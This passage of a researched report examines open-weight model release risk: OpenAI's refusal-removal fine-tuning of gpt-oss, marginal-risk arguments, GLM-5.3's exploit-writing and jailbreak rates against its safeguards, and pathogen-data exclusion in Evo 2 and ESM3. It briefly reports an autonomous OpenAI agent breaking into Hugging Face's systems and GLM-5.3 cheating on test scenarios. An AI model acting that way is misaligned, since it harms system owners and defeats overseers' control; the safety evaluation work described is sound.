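In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The published gpt-oss had never refused these challenges, so removing its refusals couldn't reveal any hidden ability. Most of its failures were general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

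OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The company also found that at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models.

The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models and mostly tested them without web access, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could do with them. This strengthens OpenAI's case that gpt-oss added little, but it also means open models as a group were probably more dangerous than the scores suggest.

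### Excluding biology from the training data

OpenAI also filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the training data, with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. It cut the amount of text from several biology datasets by about half.

To see whether halving the biology text in the training data had worked, the researchers removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two models performed about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect.

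This comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the training text about a subject, and the remaining half may still contain most of the important facts. Filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the excluded topics. The gpt-oss result is therefore weak evidence against data exclusion in general.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result may also be reassuring, because if removing biology text barely weakened the model, an attacker might gain little from training it on more. But they did not test this, and they say that restoring the filtered documents, which an attacker with the budget they imagined could attempt, could make the altered model more capable.

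### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

Absolute risk is only the first term. A model can have high absolute risk but near-zero marginal risk if an equally dangerous model is already available.

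The argument for judging a release this way is that withholding a model achieves little if equivalent ones are already available. In August 2025, an attacker without gpt-oss could have downloaded Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 instead, while researchers and businesses would have lost a useful model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes marginal risk as important for keeping restrictions proportionate to the danger.

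But the baseline rises as new open models are released, and it rose during OpenAI's own test. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the altered gpt-oss generally outperformed that model in SecureBio's assessment. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the test, and OpenAI cites them as confirming that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had decided whether to release gpt-oss before those two models appeared, it might have looked like a larger advance. After its release, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer.

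Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of some dangerous ability, and each new release scores 2 points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after ten releases the score is 70. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem and says that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on acceptable risk in advance. A 2-point increase might also go undetected, since some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide.

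Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about a series of releases and recommend considering absolute risk too. OpenAI did so in its first question, by comparing gpt-oss with a fixed level as well as with its competitors.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as already available. For biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. The public could not use that version, and OpenAI could ban anyone who kept trying to jailbreak the ordinary one, so an open-weight model with the same score is easier to misuse. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that test scores leave out other differences, such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss model needs only one GPU, so it could add risk even if a model that needs many GPUs has the same scores. Zhang (2026) notes more generally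 in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers need a shared baseline to compare marginal risks, and that one is often hard to establish.

The argument from equivalents is strongest for a developer whose model is clearly behind others that are already public, and it doesn't help one whose model would be the most dangerous available. If several developers are about equally advanced, each can cite the others' models to justify its own release, but this doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable.

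Model size may also matter. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had stopped at 120 billion parameters, because smaller models carry less risk of misuse.

### A worst case with a date

Wallace said the aim was to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the test shows only what one team got out of the model. OpenAI's model card describes the hacking results as probable lower bounds, since better tools or training could improve them.

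OpenAI still made a serious attempt, using its best training methods on a model it knew better than anyone else. Few attackers in 2025 could have matched that. But the researchers had limited specialist data, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and they used fairly simple tools. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. Someone searching for flaws in software on their own machine might manage that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

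An attacker can also apply techniques invented after release to the same downloaded file. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot prove safety. This limitation also applies to worst-case tests.

The comparison with o3 quickly became outdated. In August 2025, OpenAI considered every model it had evaluated to be well below High in cybersecurity. By September 2026, it had rated Astra "Critical", the level above High. A developer can't use the gpt-oss results to justify releasing a much more capable model.

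The absolute risk from gpt-oss can rise over time because attackers may find better ways to use it. But its marginal risk falls as stronger open models appear, because attackers have less reason to choose it.

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. They wrote that safe releases would then probably need both better defences in society and new approaches, such as models that resist harmful fine-tuning.

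### The outside reviewers

Before the release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Among other changes, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting whose questions were not available online.

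METR (2025) reported that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other, a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

This omission matters because o3 was close to the High level. According to METR, o3 scored above the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on the one about laboratory procedures. Outsiders can see that the altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't check how far below the High level either model was.

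METR's task was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change. By contrast, OpenAI describes independent evaluations, such as those of GPT-5, as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods.

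METR also pointed out a case that OpenAI had excluded. A biology company with more resources than the imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publish the result, which others could misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about professional teams that remove a model's safeguards and share the altered version. A release therefore has to be safe against the most capable group willing to publish its work, even if the developer is mainly worried about novices.

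### Few public examples from other developers

OpenAI's test did not quickly become standard practice. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language-model families released between January and October 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported testing its model after deliberate tampering. None of the reports they checked for six image and video models mentioned such tests. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot judge unpublished results.

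By November 2026, another major developer of open models supported the idea. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. They call worst-case testing under harmful fine-tuning "a necessary step" for an open release. They would also set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, and have developers repeat the relevant tests after any major change to a model or its training.

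The framework recommends these tests but doesn't show that Z.ai or anyone else runs them. It reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 while selected security partners evaluated it, but doesn't specify whether the partners fine-tuned the model for harm. The evaluations published for FLUX.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have a similar gap. More than a year after gpt-oss, no other developer of a leading open language model seems to have published a worst-case test as thorough as OpenAI's.

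## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: open models that can write cyber exploits

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, neither the altered model nor any comparison model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints, but a year later an open-weight model could. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. It withheld GLM-5.3's parameters for about two weeks for a security review, then published them.

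GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 can both write exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a software flaw to do something the software's owner has not allowed, such as running an intruder's commands.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI judged it to be as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private programming test.

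CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, so its results apply to the published file and not to Z.ai's hosted service. It tested the model's refusals in two ways and got very different results.

In one test, CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

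The other test used ten tasks from ExploitBench. In each task, a model gets a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI recorded how far the model got before it refused or a filter stopped it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

The two results are compatible. CAISI gave its 30 requests an explicitly bad purpose because many hacking tasks are dual-use, and refusing one without a stated purpose might be a mistake. A security team could legitimately ask for everything in the ExploitBench tasks, so Z.ai may never have wanted the model to refuse them. Refusal training still did not limit the more dangerous kind of work, and CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when a request isn't openly malicious.

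CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it tested the model only with prompts, and anyone with a copy can remove the refusals. The 30 requests therefore test only what a casual user would encounter.

In CAISI's tests on all 41 ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so their scores don't show what ordinary customers can do with them. Those customers get Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the safeguards on, and can't get Mythos Preview at all, while the ability CAISI measured in GLM-5.2 was available to everyone.

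### Measuring the gap between open and closed models

The usual way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to find the earliest closed model with a similar score and count the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute did this for hacking in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

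The range comes from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, graded by difficulty from those a data analyst might manage to those requiring a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model five months older.

The other kind of test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and stalled at about step 11. UK AISI gives this result less weight than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks to test on. UK AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next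 step or because it loses track of a long plan.

A run on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The difference matters to anyone who needs many attempts, though both amounts are small for an organised criminal group.

UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders can use them to find and repair flaws, and providers can monitor for misuse. Once an open model has the same ability, it is permanently available without monitoring. A gap of 4 to 7 months leaves little time to repair software that thousands of organisations have installed.

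The institute warned that its estimate might not hold. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded, and as of July nobody knew how long open models would take to match them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, the next open model, reached step 17 on average on the same network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

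K3 was still much worse at writing exploits. It did not gain the ability to run commands of its choice in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards, like those of GLM-5.2, did not stop it from trying to write exploits.

### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after that assessment. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would publish the parameters in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Until then, only selected partners could use the model.

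Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying an open release. He saw this as a sign that risk management for open models in China was maturing. Concordia later wrote its November framework for open-weight models jointly with Z.ai, so it isn't a disinterested judge, but Z.ai did delay the release and lost some time in a crowded market.

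Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It said only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Of these protections, only the refusal training comes with the download. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the parameters were public.

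The delay therefore could not make the published file much safer against a determined user, but it could give the partners a head start on finding flaws in their own software, and it gave Z.ai a chance to change its mind. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for about four months when Z.ai's partners received GLM-5.3.

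By early September the parameters were on Hugging Face, under a licence that allows almost any use. The model page, *GLM-5.3*, gives the size as 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the model would fill more than nine 80-gigabyte GPUs. The larger gpt-oss model can run on one. Few people have that much hardware at home, but a company or a criminal group can rent it. The page also lists about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made by other people.

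The same page lists Z.ai's own test results. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws and confirms they are real. ExploitGym counts how many of 869 attack-writing tasks a model completes within a time limit, here six hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
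| ExploitGym (tasks completed) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best public closed models at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. The gap may be larger than the table shows, because Z.ai lists Fable 5 "with fallback", which probably means an older Claude model answered some requests that Fable's filters flagged. Reuters, however, attributes the same scores to Mythos 5, the version without those filters. The ExploitGym times are also adjusted for how fast each model writes. Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 writes almost three times as fast as Kimi K3, so part of its lead over K3 comes from that assumed speed.

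These are a company's figures for its own product, but others have confirmed some of them. CAISI and UK AISI also measured about 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

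### Tests of the published model

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be chance. In April, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous to offer to the public, and less than five months later a model with about the same success rate on this test was free to download.

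The Anthropic team also tested the safeguards in simulated attacks, and simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker making three independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is the relevant comparison for an attacker choosing between the models, but it doesn't isolate the quality of each company's refusal training, because Claude's safeguards also include filters on Anthropic's servers, and a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has none.

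Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers or governments come to see open models as dangerous. It also had an interest in defending its decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public, which it had justified on the grounds that other developers would soon catch up and defenders needed a head start. Neither interest makes the numbers wrong, and the finding about exploits is consistent with Z.ai's own results. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though the two ran the test differently. The range of 64% to 100% has less independent support, and a different choice of attacks would have produced a different range.

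*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security company, gave the published model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and it refused none of them. Each scenario required several dependent steps in a simulated network. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and never completed the other ten. This doesn't show how often it failed at those three, but an attacker who can run the model privately can keep trying as long as the target doesn't notice.

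Irregular had seen closed models make the same progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines several hacking tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that on this index, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months before. Anthropic's result implies a gap of under five months, at least for writing exploits. Different tests give different answers, so it's hard to say whether the gap was still shrinking, but all the estimates are under a year.

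### Why data exclusion fits code badly

If refusals are so easy to remove, the obvious alternative is never to teach the model to hack. *Deep Ignorance* had some success with this approach in biology, but it is much less promising for code.

To repair a flaw, a programmer has to work out which input makes the program misbehave and why, which an attacker also needs to know. A careful programmer will then trigger the flaw on purpose to confirm that it is real and that the repair works. Using the flaw to take control of the machine requires more specialised skill, but defenders do that too, and Baptista and Chen call it a standard part of defensive security research.

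The written material for attack and defense overlaps just as much. In ExploitBench, the model receives the vulnerable program together with the patch, which is the developers' fix. A patch teaches a model how to repair that kind of mistake and also shows where the mistake was. Filtering patches and discussions of bugs out of the training data would make a model less able to attack software, but it would also remove much of what teaches it to write safe code.

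Even ordinary code in the training data can help a model with an attack. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws deliberately added to open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. Remembering the original code makes an added flaw easier to spot. A filter for hacking material would not remove popular open-source programs, so excluding that material from training would not remove this advantage. The test probably exaggerates how much memory matters, because a flaw that has always been in a program has no clean original to compare it with. In some runs, the remembered code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

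GLM-5.3 raises a further problem for anyone who filters pretraining data. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says that every improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, even though any filtering of the pretraining data would have been the same for both models.

Z.ai's model page describes the ability to write exploits as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true, since the model improved most at exploiting flaws rather than finding them. If it mostly practised finding flaws, then training for defence also made it better at attack. But Z.ai hasn't published enough about the tasks to rule out that it also trained the model directly to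 write exploits.

However, models have sometimes been much better at defence than attack. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". In several hundred attempts on flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit only twice. GLM-5.2 had a similar imbalance, scoring 77% on CyberGym and 24% on ExploitBench. A developer might hope to keep a model at that stage, useful to defenders but poor at attacking.

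The stage didn't last in either family. When Anthropic repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. With GLM-5.3, the difference between the two scores fell from 53 points to 30. One skill can therefore lag behind the other for a time, but general progress in programming seems to narrow the gap.

Developers can still avoid adding to the problem. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best public evidence on excluding hacking data from a leading open model's training, but it lowered the model's hacking score only modestly, even before anyone fine-tuned it.

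A narrower measure is to remove malware (finished malicious programs) from collections of code. An antivirus scanner can recognise known malware, much as PhotoDNA recognises known abuse images. Removing it makes a collection safer to store and share, and a model trained on that collection is less likely to reproduce a particular virus from memory. But it would do little to stop a model from finding a new flaw in a browser and writing an exploit for it, because the model doesn't need to have read any malware to do that. No published experiment seems to have measured how much malware removal reduces a model's ability to attack.

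### Z.ai's case for defenders

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for people left out of Anthropic's restricted programme. It argues that a few closed providers shouldn't decide who gets advanced defensive tools, and that open-source developers and small security teams need them too.

Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws by August, over a thousand of them serious, including some in Linux and other widely used software. It offered to audit selected open-source projects and released a service that scans code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

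In July 2026 an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack, and Axios adds that it did so after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. A victim in the middle of a break-in has to analyse malicious code and commands, which a filter can easily misclassify as an attack. Hugging Face had no time to wait for a provider to approve its account, and using an open model required no such approval.

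This is a strong argument for giving defenders models that don't refuse, but a weaker one for publishing the parameters, because defenders can get part of the benefit without that. Z.ai could have audited open-source projects with a model it kept on its own servers, and vetted users of closed services can get the restrictions lifted. Anthropic says its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. An open release does more for defenders who can't pass a vetting process, don't trust the provider with their code, or don't discover that they need help until an attack has begun. Despite their criticism, Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people secure their systems.

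Attackers gain from the same features, above all privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 is a greater worry than Anthropic's stronger Mythos because criminals can run it without a provider watching. Saxe describes cybercrime as an economy in which no single task is the bottleneck, so a private assistant that is fairly good at many tasks could change it more than a stronger one that few people can use. If that's right, exploit-writing scores measure only part of the danger, and GLM-5.2's gap behind the best closed models matters less than it seems.

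Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on how fast people fix the flaws the models find. Defenders have to fix a flaw and then get every user to install the fix, because an attacker needs only one unpatched system. A two-week head start is useful for finding flaws but very short for getting every user to install the fixes.

Lawfare published a more resigned view, that everyone will be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing public and private systems. It calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That is a fair description of GLM-5.3, which nobody can now recall. The argument is less persuasive for models that developers haven't yet published, since a delay of several months gives defenders time to secure systems as Lawfare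 recommends.

### The search for an attack

In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that no serious attack had been publicly traced to GLM-5.3. This still appears true in early December, about three months after the release. People have tried to use the model for attacks, since at least one uploader marketed a modified copy for that purpose before Hugging Face removed it.

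In the closest reported case, researchers at the security company Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios' account doesn't name the model behind the agents, and GLM-5.2 isn't known to have been involved. The attackers can't have been using the published version of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai announced that model a few days after the report appeared.

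Lambert's observation counts against the most urgent warnings. If the model had quickly turned many amateurs into capable hackers, somebody would probably have noticed by now. The observation is weaker evidence about skilled attackers. The provider of a closed model has logs of criminals' requests and can announce what it finds, but nobody else has a record of the requests an attacker makes to a privately run model. An exploit doesn't usually reveal which model helped to write it, so investigators would have to seize the attacker's computer or find traces of the model on a system it had broken into. Large break-ins can also take months to discover.

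## Evo 2 and ESM3-open: biological models trained without certain viruses

Data exclusion suits code badly because models learn attack and defence from the same material, but it looks better suited to models trained on DNA or proteins. Biologists usually record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can leave out a group of viruses without a classifier to predict each document's topic. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known open-weight models, excluded viruses this way. Since late 2025, several teams have tested how long the protection lasts.

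### What genome and protein models do

A genome language model trains on DNA much as a text model trains on sentences. DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T, and the model learns to predict the next letter from the ones before it. It can then continue a sequence or score how probable an existing one is. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a mutation that greatly lowers a gene's score is more likely to damage the gene. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones in a gene linked to breast cancer.

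A protein language model usually learns by filling in hidden parts of proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most of a cell's functions. ESM3 also handles a protein's three-dimensional shape and function, so a scientist can specify part of each and get a protein that fits. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, the model's developers used it to design a working fluorescent protein that was only 58% similar to the closest known one.

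Refusal training doesn't obviously apply to such models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that they have no representation of a user's intent and can't refuse a request. An open release also prevents the developer from monitoring use through its own servers. Data exclusion has therefore become the usual safeguard, and AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited such exclusion to justify publishing a model's parameters.

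### What the makers left out

Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025 with Nvidia and several universities. The developers trained the model on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from more than 128,000 genomes, but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants). *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers as wanting to ensure that the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". Unlike most developers of open-weight models, they published the training data, so outsiders can check what is missing.

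Viruses that infect bacteria stayed in the training data. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that researchers have used Evo 2 to design such viruses, and that some of them infected and killed bacteria. These viruses are harmless to people, but the result makes the developers' caution easier to understand.

ESM3-open, the openly released version of ESM3, has 1.4 billion parameters, while the largest ESM3 has 98 billion. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says that the developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

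*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that the exclusions made both models worse at tasks involving viruses. It also reports that ESM3's exclusion was incomplete, because testers could still recover some hazardous proteins from the model.

### Fine-tuning Evo 2 on excluded viruses

Black and colleagues published their test in November 2025. One of them, the Stanford professor Tina Hernandez-Boussard, had helped the Evo 2 team plan a responsible release. They fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. As a control, they fine-tuned another on viruses that infect bacteria, to see how much of any improvement came from the excluded material itself.

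The main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. A model that always gave each of the four DNA letters an equal probability would score 4.

On viral sequences that none of the versions had trained on, median perplexity was 3.83 for the published model, 3.55 after fine-tuning on human-infecting viruses, and 3.73 for the fine-tuned control. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant, but with only 12 unseen sequences, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Random guessing among the four nucleotides would score 4, so even the best version predicted unfamiliar viruses only a little better than chance. On the sequences used for fine-tuning, that version's perplexity fell to 2.16, which suggests that it mostly learned those particular viruses and few patterns that apply to others.

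The second test was closer to a possible misuse. It measured whether the model could distinguish mutations with a particular worrying effect from mutations without it, in a virus absent from both the original training and the fine-tuning. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen mutation with the effect above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The published model and the control did no better than guessing. The version fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses scored 0.59, while a tool built for this one task scored about 0.8.

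Fine-tuning restored some capability, but too little to make Evo 2 the best choice even among existing tools. Black and colleagues conclude that data exclusion makes misuse harder but can be circumvented. Their results support this, though the evidence of recovery is thin.

The researchers tested only the model's predictions, not its ability to design sequences, which is more relevant to the danger Evo 2's developers had in mind. They also withheld their code and some of their methods as hazardous, which makes the work safer to publish but harder to check. Their computing power was limited, so a better-equipped team might have recovered more.

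Black and colleagues also doubt that perplexity is a good measure of how dangerous a model is. A vaccine developer needs a design that works reliably, but someone with harmful aims can tolerate many failures, so a model with a poor average score could still be dangerous if it occasionally produced a design that worked. They want researchers to develop tests sensitive enough to rule out a harm, since most current tests can only show that one is present.

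### Close relatives, distant relatives and leftover signals

A month earlier, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had tested Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Their framework, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and how severely a virus affects its host.

They fine-tuned the model on some viruses and tested it on others. When the fine-tuning data included close relatives of the test virus, the model soon predicted that virus about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it was originally trained on. Fine-tuning on more distant relatives helped much less. In one experiment perplexity fell by about a fifth but stayed above the level for harmless DNA, and in another it did not fall significantly. Excluding a single virus from the training data therefore offers little protection if its close relatives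 are available, but excluding a broader group makes recovery harder.

The researchers also found that Evo 2 retained part of the ability despite the exclusion. Its own scores were nearly useless for predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses, but predictions based on its internal signals, even without fine-tuning, were about as good as those from a protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses. This is likely because viral genes follow many of the same rules as other genes, and Evo 2 had learned those rules from the rest of its data.

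Some of this performance could have come from the examples the researchers used to interpret the signals. To check, they repeated the test with an ordinary text model that had not been trained on DNA. Evo 2 did about 50% better, so at least some of the information came from its own training.

Matching the unfiltered protein model is a low standard, however. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language summary by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, puts the correlation between Evo 2's predictions and laboratory measurements at only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. They call the model's abilities "too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponized today". The severity test also covered only one type of virus, so the result may not hold for others.

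### Weak results across the field

Like Evo 2, other genetic models perform poorly on unfamiliar viruses. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 models on tasks such as classifying viruses and completing their sequences. The models did much worse on groups of viruses that were absent from the data used to train them for the task, and on viruses discovered more recently. The variety of species in a model's original training data mattered more than its size, which supports the idea that controlling training data is a sensible way to control what a model can do.

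In ViroBench, models with low perplexity often produced sequences that lacked the structure a working gene needs. A drop in perplexity after fine-tuning therefore shows that a model has become better at predicting viral DNA, but not that it could design a virus that works.

In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black think a fine-tuned Evo 2 probably adds little risk at present, because other public models already do better on some misuse-relevant tasks. They are more worried about future models that are much more capable but have the same safeguard.

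They also expect the safeguard to weaken as AI coding agents take over work that used to require an expert. In a small case study, one of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used such an agent to repeat the main experiment by Black and colleagues. As in the original experiment, the fine-tuned model improved on unseen viruses, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The study had no comparison group without an agent, so it can't show how much the agent helped. It does suggest that excluding data will provide less protection if that protection depends on fine-tuning being difficult.

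### A comparison with unfiltered twins

Neither of the 2025 studies had a version of Evo 2 trained on the excluded viruses, so they could measure how much the model improved but not how much of the lost ability it had regained. In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues addressed this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute. They trained protein models from scratch with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

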